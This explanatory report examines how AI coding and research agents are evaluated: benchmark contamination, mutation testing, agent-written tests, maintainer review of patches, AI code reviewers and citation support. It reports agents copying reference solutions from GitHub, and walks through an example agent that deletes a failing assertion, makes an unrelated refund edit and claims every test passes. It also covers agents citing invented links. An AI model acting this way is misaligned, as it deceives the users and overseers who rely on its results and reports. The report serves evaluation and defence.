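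An agent with internet access can look up the solution instead of remembering it. While preparing the revised benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed only 237 of them. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied the answer from the project's own history. The firm replaced it with a benchmark called DeepSWE.

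Evaluators can block this route fairly easily. To produce the model scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI runs agents without network access and deletes all project history from after the issue. Dan and colleagues do much the same and also grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, so nothing else the agent changed can affect the tests. These measures don't remove what a model learned in training.

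### What the laboratories report

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how AI companies were still reporting scores on public coding benchmarks in the spring of 2026, but with warnings. In its April announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a score on SWE-Bench Pro and noted that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic said in a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version.

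The companies also reported results on their own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with its previous model on an internal coding evaluation, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, used its own CursorBench.

A model is less likely to have memorised private tasks, but people outside the company can't check whether the tests require a function name that the instructions never gave, or accept half-finished work. Outside engineers needed many hours to find such faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, even with access to every task.

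Ganhotra wants companies to publish an audit trail with every score, including scores on internal benchmarks. It would list the hidden requirements in the tests, the results of any audit and the checks for leaks, and give a second score on the cleaner tasks where a benchmark has them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro also falls short of this standard, because the company published the number of broken tasks but did not identify them. Nobody else can therefore use the audit to recalculate a model's score with the broken tasks removed.

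## Finding the gaps in a test suite

*Mutation testing* finds lenient tests by experiment, so a reviewer doesn't have to imagine bad patches that would pass them. A tester copies a program that passes all its tests, adds one fault to the copy, and runs the same tests on this *mutant*. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives, and the tester has found a fault that these tests would miss.

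Repeating this with many mutants gives the *mutation score*, the share of mutants that the tests kill. Most of the faults are small and mechanical. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) flip comparisons, swap plus and minus signs and change numbers to zero, making up to 120 such edits per project. The share of mutants that survive estimates b, the share of wrong work that passes, but only for faults like the planted ones.

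### A test that runs every line and checks almost nothing

Suppose an airline carries 20 kilograms of baggage free and charges $2 for each extra kilogram.

```
def baggage_fee(kilos):
    if kilos <= 20:
        return 0
    return 2 * (kilos - 20)
```

A test calls the function twice:

```
assert baggage_fee(15) == 0
assert baggage_fee(25) >= 0
```

The first call runs the condition and the first return, and the second call runs the last line. *Line coverage*, the share of lines that the tests run, is therefore 100%. Yet if the body of the function were replaced with `return 0`, both assertions would still hold, although the airline would no longer charge anybody. Changing the second assertion to `== 10` kills this mutant.

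*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) describes coverage as a measure of how extensively tests exercise the code, and mutation testing as a measure of how well they detect faults. Tests with high coverage can still miss faults, because running a faulty line is not enough to detect the fault. The test must also use an input for which the fault changes the result, and compare that result with the right value.

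The corrected test still fails to kill a mutant that begins `if kilos <= 21`. Bags of 15 and 25 kilograms still cost the same, and only a 21-kilogram bag is wrongly carried free. *Branch coverage*, which counts the outcomes of each condition that the tests exercise, would not reveal the gap, since the test already takes both branches.

Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original program. If the condition becomes `kilos < 20`, a passenger with exactly 20 kilograms reaches the last line and pays 2 × 0, which is still nothing. No test can kill such an *equivalent mutant*, so it shouldn't count against the tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) excludes equivalent mutants from its definition of the mutation score. Somebody has to identify them first, which can take careful reading.

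### Tying tests to requirements

La, Jo and colleagues (2026) combined mutation testing with a list of requirements in *GameEngineBench*, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent adds a missing feature to a video game. They broke each task's description into observable requirements and mapped 1,032 of the 1,114 hidden tests to the requirement each one checks. A map like this can expose a requirement that has no test. Mutation testing alone may miss that gap if the reference solution never implemented the requirement, because there is no code to break.

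La and colleagues then planted 567 faults in copies of the reference solutions for 72 tasks, using only faults that reviewers had judged to be valid and to change the program's behavior. The tests rejected 550 of the faulty copies (97%). They call this rate an upper bound because they had used the same faults to find and repair weak tests. Most of the 17 copies that passed resembled the 21-kilogram case, because the tests' inputs or assertions did not distinguish them from the reference solution.

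Which part of the system a test checks also matters. In a networked game, the server may compute a player's health correctly but never send it to the other players. The tests caught 65 of 67 planted faults of this general kind, but they caught 51 of those only by checking a player's copy of the game instead of the server's. Agents make such mistakes too. Of 493 submissions that passed every smaller-scale test, 209 (42%) failed at least one test that ran a full game session.

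### Tests that agents write

Coding agents now write many of the tests used to check their own work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 test-writing tasks in real projects. An agent's tests had to pass on the working code and fail after the researchers replaced it with a stub that does nothing. A model judge also checked that the tests covered a list of required cases. The best system, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded in about 44% of its runs.

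One task involved a function in the document manager paperless-ngx that applies a user's rules to incoming mail. The stub was again `return 0`. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages the function had already processed, and asserted that the result was 0, that a call counter stayed at 0 and that both messages were still in the mailbox. A function that does nothing would pass all three checks. The reference tests used cases with a visible effect, such as deleting messages so that the mailbox shrinks from three to one.

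Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents tested what a function should do (the postcondition), but seldom what it should not do or should leave unchanged (the frame condition). The paperless-ngx example suggests that one test should cover both. The test mailbox could hold one message that the rule should delete and one that it should keep. A stub would fail the assertion that the first message is gone, and a function that deleted everything would fail the assertion that the second is still there.

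Agents look better when their tests are compared with ordinary human ones. Pasternak and colleagues removed the tests from 240 open-source projects, then let Claude Code, Codex and Cursor see the code and asked them to write new tests. On average, the agents' tests killed more mutants than the originals. The advantage shrank as projects grew, and on the largest ones, of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's tests were roughly level with the human ones. Much of Claude Code's advantage came from writing more tests, typically over seven times as many as people had.

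The researchers also read the records of 675 runs by Codex. In 56% of them, the agent never tried to measure coverage, so it had evidence that its tests passed but not of which code they left untested. In 11%, it kept assertions with incorrect expected results. Some of these assertions preserved behaviour that the agent itself had identified as an error, so a test will fail when someone fixes the error.

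*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) sets a harder problem. An agent must write a full set of tests for a command-line program from a detailed description, typically more than 5,000 words long, without seeing any code. The benchmark has 165 programs with an average of 74 mutants each, and every mutant breaks one stated requirement. These faults are much narrower than a flipped comparison. In 73% of cases, exactly one test in the reference suite catches the mutant.

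Claude Opus 5 killed 55.5% of the mutants, the most of the six models tested. GPT-6 Astra killed 50.1%, and the other four each killed less than 40%. Yet 96% of Opus 5's tests were valid, meaning they passed on the reference program. The top two models understood the description well enough to write programs that passed about 92% of the reference tests, but not well enough to test the software thoroughly.

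The missing tests were often simple. The description of ast-grep, a tool for searching code, requires its `run` command to accept several files. One mutant ignores the second file. Opus 5 caught this mutant with a two-file test, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one file and missed it. Another mutant produces a setup script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5 requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned the right commands, so the wrong script passed.

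Letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the reference program only raised its score from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear requirements don't seem to be the main obstacle. Combining tests from different models didn't help much either. Opus 5, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus 5 alone on the same count.

It's hard to say how far the 55.5% carries over to everyday work. Real faults are often broader than these mutants and so easier to catch, but real descriptions are much poorer. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their descriptions of 30 programs with the developers' own documentation, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

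### Adding tests after the fact

Mutants show that a suite has gaps, but not whether any agent's incorrect work has passed because of them. To find that out, a tester can write new tests and run them on work that has already passed. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task and ran them on both the reference patch and the agents' patches. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches by hand.

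In a task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts, a curve-fitting function must handle missing data. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows. GPT-4o wrote a test in which only an x value was missing, and a patch from one of IBM's agents stopped with an error.

Yu and colleagues counted 345 wrongly accepted patches, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified, and found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Weak tests caused some of these errors, and the grading program caused others by misreading its own logs. In one case, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. In Verified, the added tests exposed 92 bad patches and a corrected log reader exposed 79.

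New tests can be wrong too, so each apparent failure needs checking. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) describes an elaborate procedure for this, used on AtCoder, a programming contest site whose hidden tests decide whether a contestant's program is accepted. An agent saw only the problem statement and one correct solution, and wrote inputs meant to break faulty programs. Eight accepted solutions provided the expected output, and slow but simple programs settled disagreements. A separate program rejected any input that the problem statement doesn't allow.

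With these safeguards, Codex's tests exposed faults in 589 (2.9%) of the 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted. Five agents together exposed 906. The safeguards were necessary, because the researchers discarded 1,094 other accusations that rested entirely on forbidden inputs. Codex's tests also missed 1,136 programs that AtCoder's official tests had rejected, so it is better to add the agents' tests to the official ones than to choose between them.

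AtCoder's problems are small and precisely stated, and people wrote the programs in that study. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to agents' work on larger tasks. For each run that passed, an AI agent lists the requirements in the task's instructions, reads the run's code and writes new tests for any requirement that the code may break. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it, the run fails it, and a second AI agent agrees that the instructions require the behaviour it checks.

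In one run, the agent had to write code that let programmers assign values to selected positions in a list. The official tests always copied values from a separate list, so they missed a bug. When TestJack's test reversed a list in place by assigning it to itself, the code overwrote values before reading them. In another run, the agent had to make compressed data smaller than a baseline. It cut off the end of the data, which left an invalid file, but the official tests compared only the lengths.

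| Benchmark | Passed runs examined | Runs that failed a new test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

The overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied four-fifths of the failures. DeepSWE uses handwritten tests to avoid the weaknesses of tests copied from old pull requests, so its high rate is surprising. Its tasks may have more requirements to break. If TestJack's verdicts are right, a pass on DeepSWE was correct at most 56% of the time, compared with 92% on SWE-bench Verified.

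Whether the verdicts are right depends on what the instructions require. Anyone can rerun a new test and see the code fail, but an AI model decided that the tested behaviour was part of the task. Where the instructions only implied a requirement, Yao and colleagues blamed the instructions rather than the run if most models with passing runs had ignored that requirement.

A cheaper version of TestJack examines a few runs of each task in depth and reuses the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72% of the failures that the full version had found, at 15% of the cost. But the full version had found no fault with about half of the runs that the cheaper version rejected, which Yao and colleagues attribute mainly to vague instructions.

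Looking at the agent's code seems worth the expense. An older method, SWE-ABS, generates its extra tests before it is given any agent's work. On the same three benchmarks, it found only 10% of the failures that the full version of TestJack found.

### When the code and its tests share a mistake

Suppose the airline's rule reads, "Bags up to 20 kg travel free. Above that, the charge is $2 per kilogram." An agent may take this to mean that a heavier bag is charged for its whole weight. It writes code that charges $50 for a 25 kg bag and a test that expects $50. The test passes, even though the correct charge is $10 for the 5 kg over the limit.

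*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, like the shared geometry mistake in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Mutation testing can't reveal this kind of failure because it plants faults in the agent's program and treats the original as correct. The agent's test would even kill a mutant that charged the correct fee of $10.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's faulty code affects the tests it writes afterwards. They had five models solve short Python problems and kept wrong solutions whose faults were fairly hard to detect. The models' tests detected about 14% of the faults when written after the faulty code and 25% when written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

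These were mostly small models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the percentages may not apply to stronger agents. Writing the tests first clearly helped, but those tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, and a model can misread the instructions before it writes anything.

A second agent can write the tests instead. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?*, this helps only if the second agent doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation by reading its code, explanation or tests. Two agents running on the same model may still misread a sentence in the same way. A person who knows what the rule means is a more independent check and can read one short test quickly.

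For bug fixes, Anthropic recommends doing this check before the repair. The agent first writes a test that reproduces the bug. The developer runs it, confirms that it fails for the expected reason, and saves it in the project's history. The agent then fixes the code without editing the test.

If a bug lets passengers with 21-kilogram bags travel free, the test should expect a fee of $2 and fail because the function returned 0. If the test passes before the bug is fixed, it either expects the wrong fee or doesn't trigger the bug. A failure caused by a misspelled function name is no better, since correcting the spelling alone might make the test pass.

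A bug can remain even after the code passes a test that existed before the fix and that the agent could not rewrite. The agent could add a special case for 21 kilograms and still charge the wrong fee for 22, so Anthropic's description of such a test as "proof the bug is gone" is too strong. The developer should also test a few other weights and run the older tests.

The sequence also fails if the agent can weaken the test while fixing the code. A *hook*, a small program that runs automatically at set points in the agent's work, can block edits to test files during the fix. Without one, a reviewer has to read the diff and reject any change to a test.

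## What reading the diff adds

Suppose an airline's software lets bags of up to 23 kilograms travel free, although the limit should be 20. A passenger with a 21-kilogram bag pays nothing, and a developer asks an agent to fix the fee. The developer has already saved a test that expects $2 for 21 kilograms and $4 for 22. The agent reports that every test passes and submits this diff:

```
fees/baggage.py
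  def baggage_fee(kilos):
+     if kilos == 21:
+         return 2 * (kilos - 20)
      if kilos <= 23:
          return 0
      return 2 * (kilos - 20)

fees/refunds.py
  def refund(booking):
-     return booking.paid - CANCELLATION_FEE
+     return booking.paid

tests/test_baggage.py
  def test_baggage_fee():
      assert baggage_fee(15) == 0
      assert baggage_fee(21) == 2
-     assert baggage_fee(22) == 4
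      assert baggage_fee(25) == 10
```

A plus sign marks a line the agent added, and a minus sign marks one it removed. Unmarked lines are unchanged and appear only for context.

The list of changed files is the quickest part of the diff to read. Here it includes `refunds.py`, although the request has nothing to do with refunds. The agent edited that file so that passengers who cancel no longer pay the cancellation fee. This violates the frame condition, and the baggage tests can't detect it because they never call the edited function. A reviewer can notice the edit without having predicted it, but a test would catch it only if someone had thought to write one beforehand.

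Part of this check can run automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes coding agents. Its grading criteria come from *maintainers*, the developers who decide which changes go into a project. The criteria can limit which files a patch touches and how many lines it changes.

Every test passes because the agent edited the test file to delete the assertion for 22 kilograms, which would have failed. Changing `== 4` to `>= 0` would have had the same effect and been easier to overlook. Agents don't seem to weaken tests more often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects and found that those written with an agent's help were less likely to delete or modify tests than human-written ones of the same size, and more likely to add them. But the study covered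 only merged changes, and reviewers may have rejected the worst cases.

The condition `kilos == 21` fixes only the bag in the complaint, whereas the right fix is to change 23 to 20. It also duplicates the formula in the last line, so if the airline raises its price to $3, someone has to remember to change both copies. Tests of today's fees can't reveal the duplication because both copies give the same result.

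A patch can also break a project's conventions without changing what the program does. One FrontierCode task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that handles all warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first through the new function and wrote the others straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way. But if a developer later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there.

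### What a diff cannot show

A diff shows changes to a program's text, so the reviewer has to work out how the program will behave. Speed is especially hard to judge from a diff. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had merged, nine gave no significant speedup or made the program slower on the main workload. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

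Somebody has to time both versions of the code to find out whether storing results for reuse is an improvement, even when it looks like an obvious one. The tests accompanying most of the merged fixes were no help because they also passed on the unfixed code. FrontierCode guards against this by running an agent's new tests on the original code, where they must fail.

Other faults depend on code that the diff leaves out. A function that starts returning prices in cents looks fine until the reviewer finds another file that expects dollars. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected known bugs and the pull requests that had introduced them. In open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the diff itself, compared with only 22.8% in two large private codebases. Finding the rest required knowing the project, reading other files or running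 the program.

A diff also omits anything the agent did without changing the project's files. If the agent ran a command that deleted bookings from a live database, only the trace would record it.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In March 2026, the research organisation METR published a study of how often patches that pass their tests would also satisfy a project's maintainers. It recruited four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that agents running on five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

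The maintainers read the patches on GitHub and either accepted each one or asked for changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, although they may sometimes have guessed. Hiding the source matters because some reviewers react to it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' reasons for closing pull requests they identified as AI slop ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me".

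METR also mixed in 47 human patches that these projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Standards may have changed since the original merge, or a different reviewer may have wanted something else. A rejection by one maintainer is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad.

To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The automated scores stay the same, because every human patch passes the tests. On average, maintainers' acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it after.

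METR calculated both gaps as shares of all attempts, counting those that failed the tests as rejected. Five models tried 95 issues each, and about 56% of the attempts passed. Subtracting the 24.2-point gap leaves about 32% that maintainers would merge, or a little over half of the patches that passed. METR's summary says maintainers would reject roughly half.

The division assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one (a = 0.68 and b = 0 in the earlier formula). If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the 34% in the example would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, instead of 50%. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

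METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches, using 31 patches that had failed them. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues these covered. METR had not chosen the patches at random, but the result gives little reason to think that unfair tests explain the gap.

### Taste or correctness?

Reviewers consider taste as well as correctness when deciding whether to merge a patch, and a user who only wants the bug fixed may not care how the code looks. METR therefore asked reviewers for their main reason for rejecting each patch. A patch might fail to fix the reported problem, break other code, or fall short on quality, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. Either of the first two faults makes a patch wrong regardless of taste.

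METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. More of Claude Opus 4's unsuccessful patches failed only on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

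The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to one they would merge. A patch with a few badly chosen names should still score above 80%, and about 85% of the human patches did. METR's averages imply that a little under 60% of the AI patches that passed the tests scored above 80%, while the maintainers would merge just under 40%. Minor complaints must therefore explain some of the rejections, but about four in ten of the passing AI patches didn't meet even this lower standard.

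Stricter tests give a lower estimate of how many passing patches malfunction. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) report that 18.6% of the 14,446 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, produced by 39 agents, failed the extra tests from SWE-ABS. TestJack's figure for the same benchmark was 7.6%. These studies cover different agents from METR's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that faulty behaviour accounts for a substantial minority of the maintainers' rejections. Many of the other rejections probably concern problems like the duplicated fee formula, which does no harm until somebody has to change it.

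### How far METR's result extends

The maintainers worked without *continuous integration*, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each proposed change. METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, and this request favoured the agents.

Each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

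The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest has higher standards or the maintainer who reviewed for it was just stricter.

The evidence on progress over time is weak. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that a flat line fits the merge rates better than a rising one, but data on five models from before late 2025 can't settle that question, and they don't cover later models.

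METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used tasks with much longer human patches, which changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge. Even the four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair each. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

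FrontierCode comes closest to a follow-up with newer models. A patch scores zero if it breaks any rule the maintainers consider essential, and otherwise earns points for quality. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

These scores combine correctness with quality, so they don't show how many patches passed the tests but failed for another reason. They are also based on written criteria, some applied by a model judge, rather than a fresh decision by a maintainer. Cognition has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, so the June scores are out of date.

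### How well people spot faults

Human reviewers often disagree about how to classify review comments and how changes were verified, as well as whether to merge. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Any two of them gave the same label 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the pair. In *VeeReview* (2026), people judged how the changes in 25 pull requests had been verified. Their agreement was 0.154 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

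Faults also get past review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests written by agents and 5,044 written by humans in the same projects and period. The odds of needing a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. Reviewers may miss a larger share of the faults in agents' code, or that code may contain more faults to begin with.

Code review may be getting less careful. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers on projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the direct cause.

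Yang and colleagues report that people caught 50% of the bugs in their benchmark, but this only reflects how they built it, with about half of the bugs taken from reviewers' comments before a merge and the other half from repairs afterwards. Human reviewers had let through all the bugs in the second group, which makes it a useful test for AI reviewers. In its five top-ranked comments, Claude Opus 5 named 64.2% of these bugs and 79.6% of the ones people had caught.

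### How well models spot faults

Across both groups, Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. AI reviewers did worse on large diffs and on bugs that weren't visible in the diff. Some were misled by descriptions or comments in the code. AI reviewers were better than people at finding severe bugs but worse at finding problems that make code hard to maintain.

Yang and colleagues counted the known bugs that reviewers found, and Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request. A team that wants to block bad patches automatically needs a verdict on each patch and an estimate of how often the reviewer rejects good work. Shen and colleagues collected such verdicts and measured wrongful rejections on 90 agent-written patches for Django, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, using the SWE-ABS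 tests and a later check of every label. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, and the model's effort was set to low, medium or high.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 3 |
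| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 4 |

Even at high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches. It accepted 94% of the correct ones, so its approval roughly doubles the odds that a patch is correct. If 83.3% of patches that pass the tests are correct, 91.2% of those that Opus also accepts will be correct. That is a useful gain for about 12 cents a review, but nearly one accepted patch in eleven would still be wrong.

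The labels may make the reviewers look worse than they are. An AI model compared the failing tests with the issues and judged that, for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the issue didn't require the behaviour being tested, so reviewers may have been right to accept some of them. With these 32 patches excluded, the benefit of extra effort was no longer statistically clear for any of the three models.

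Memory may also affect the verdicts. Given only the issue text, Opus reproduced every new line of the official fix for 38 of 67 issues. It accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews where it seemed to rely on its memory of the fix, compared with 46% in other reviews. Recognising a fix might make a reviewer less careful, but those patches may also have been harder to judge.

AI reviewers can look much more accurate when they are tested on planted bugs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of programs with a planted bug, and wrongly rejected about 4% of correct ones when asked only for a verdict. The Django patches were probably harder to judge because every wrong one had already passed a set of tests. A company choosing an AI reviewer should therefore test it on mistakes that the company's existing checks missed.

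Some unsuitable patches contain no bug. Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine, went from about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted 12 in under three hours. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, a maintainer's account, Lamb (2026) complains of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom without fixing the cause. An AI reviewer that compares such a patch with its description may find nothing wrong, because the mistake was proposing the change at all.

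## Does the cited source support the sentence?

A research agent's report has no tests to run, but most of its factual sentences cite a web page, so a checker can compare each sentence with the page it cites. Suppose an agent writes a report on the baggage fees of Northway, an invented airline. One sentence reads "Northway doubled its fee to $4 per kilogram in March 2026" and links to a news article. The agent may have made up the address, or the article may be real but no longer online. If the page loads, it may be about Northway's new planes, or it may cover the fee increase but give the date as May. The agent may also quote the article's exact words, "the fee will double to $4", but leave out the end of the sentence, "on flights to Canada".

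Each of these faults needs its own check, and a citation can pass one and fail the next.

| Question | What can answer it | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Did the address ever exist? | A program that searches a web archive | The page is gone |
| Does the page load? | A program that requests it | The page is about something else |
| Is the page on the subject? | A model judge or a person | The page lacks the claimed fact |
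| Does a passage support the whole sentence? | A model judge or a person | The agent misquotes the passage |
| Is the quotation exact? | A program that compares the text | The agent left out a condition |
| Is the quotation in context? | A model judge or a person who reads the surrounding text | The source is mistaken |

*Citation support* means that the cited page contains the evidence for the sentence. The sentence may still be false, because the page may be wrong or out of date. A sentence without support may be true.

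### Invented links and dead links

When a program requests a page, the server replies with a status code. Code 200 means the page loaded, 404 means there is no such page, and 403 means the server refuses the request. A 404 doesn't show whether the page ever existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. They called an address stale if the archive had a copy, and otherwise concluded that a model had probably invented it.

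They applied this method to reports by ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report collecting 53,090 addresses, but their counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of addresses didn't load, and 3.0% to 13.3% appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest rates of both. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of addresses didn't load, but about two-thirds of those were for pages that had once existed.

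The right fix depends on why the links fail. An agent with many stale links needs a fresher search index, while one that invents URLs could be limited to pages it has visited. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date.

Rao and colleagues describe their estimate of invented links as a lower bound, but gaps in the archive inflate it. If a real page disappears and the archive never saved it, its link looks invented. Some websites return a page for any address, which makes invented links look real.

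The researchers also gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that performs these checks while the model is writing. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but kept producing addresses that the program had already flagged.

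This experiment measured only whether the final links load. An agent that replaces a dead link with a live one may have found a better source, or just a page that loads.

### Relevant pages without the evidence

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models web search and a set of research queries, then applied these questions to the linked citations in the models' reports. One program extracted the links and the sentences they were attached to, then fetched every page. Another recorded whether each link worked. A model judge assessed whether the page was on the subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

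*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, gives an example of a citation that is relevant but doesn't support its sentence. The sentence "The Taylor series is a finite sum of terms" is linked to a calculus textbook that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

For all 11 proprietary models that Onweller and colleagues tested, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant. The share of citations that supported their sentences ranged from 39% to 77% across these models. The table shows five of them.

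| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported by the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject therefore learns very little about whether those pages support the sentences that cite them. None of GPT-5.4's links in this table were broken, but the judge found that fewer than half of its citations supported the sentences they were attached to.

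The paper calls the last measure factual accuracy, but "support" is a better name because the judge also had to fail a sentence if the page didn't mention the fact. The paper describes 130 queries, but every model's success rate at producing a report with citations is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 queries per model.

More searching seemed to make support worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while relevance stayed above 92%. They suggest that the models lose track of which fact came from which page. Another possible reason is that reports based on more pages contain more sentences that combine several sources, which the researchers' method handles badly.

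Agents may also cite pages they have read very little of. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a small model that runs on a laptop and varied how much of each source it was given. When the limit rose from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58%.

### Citation recall and citation precision

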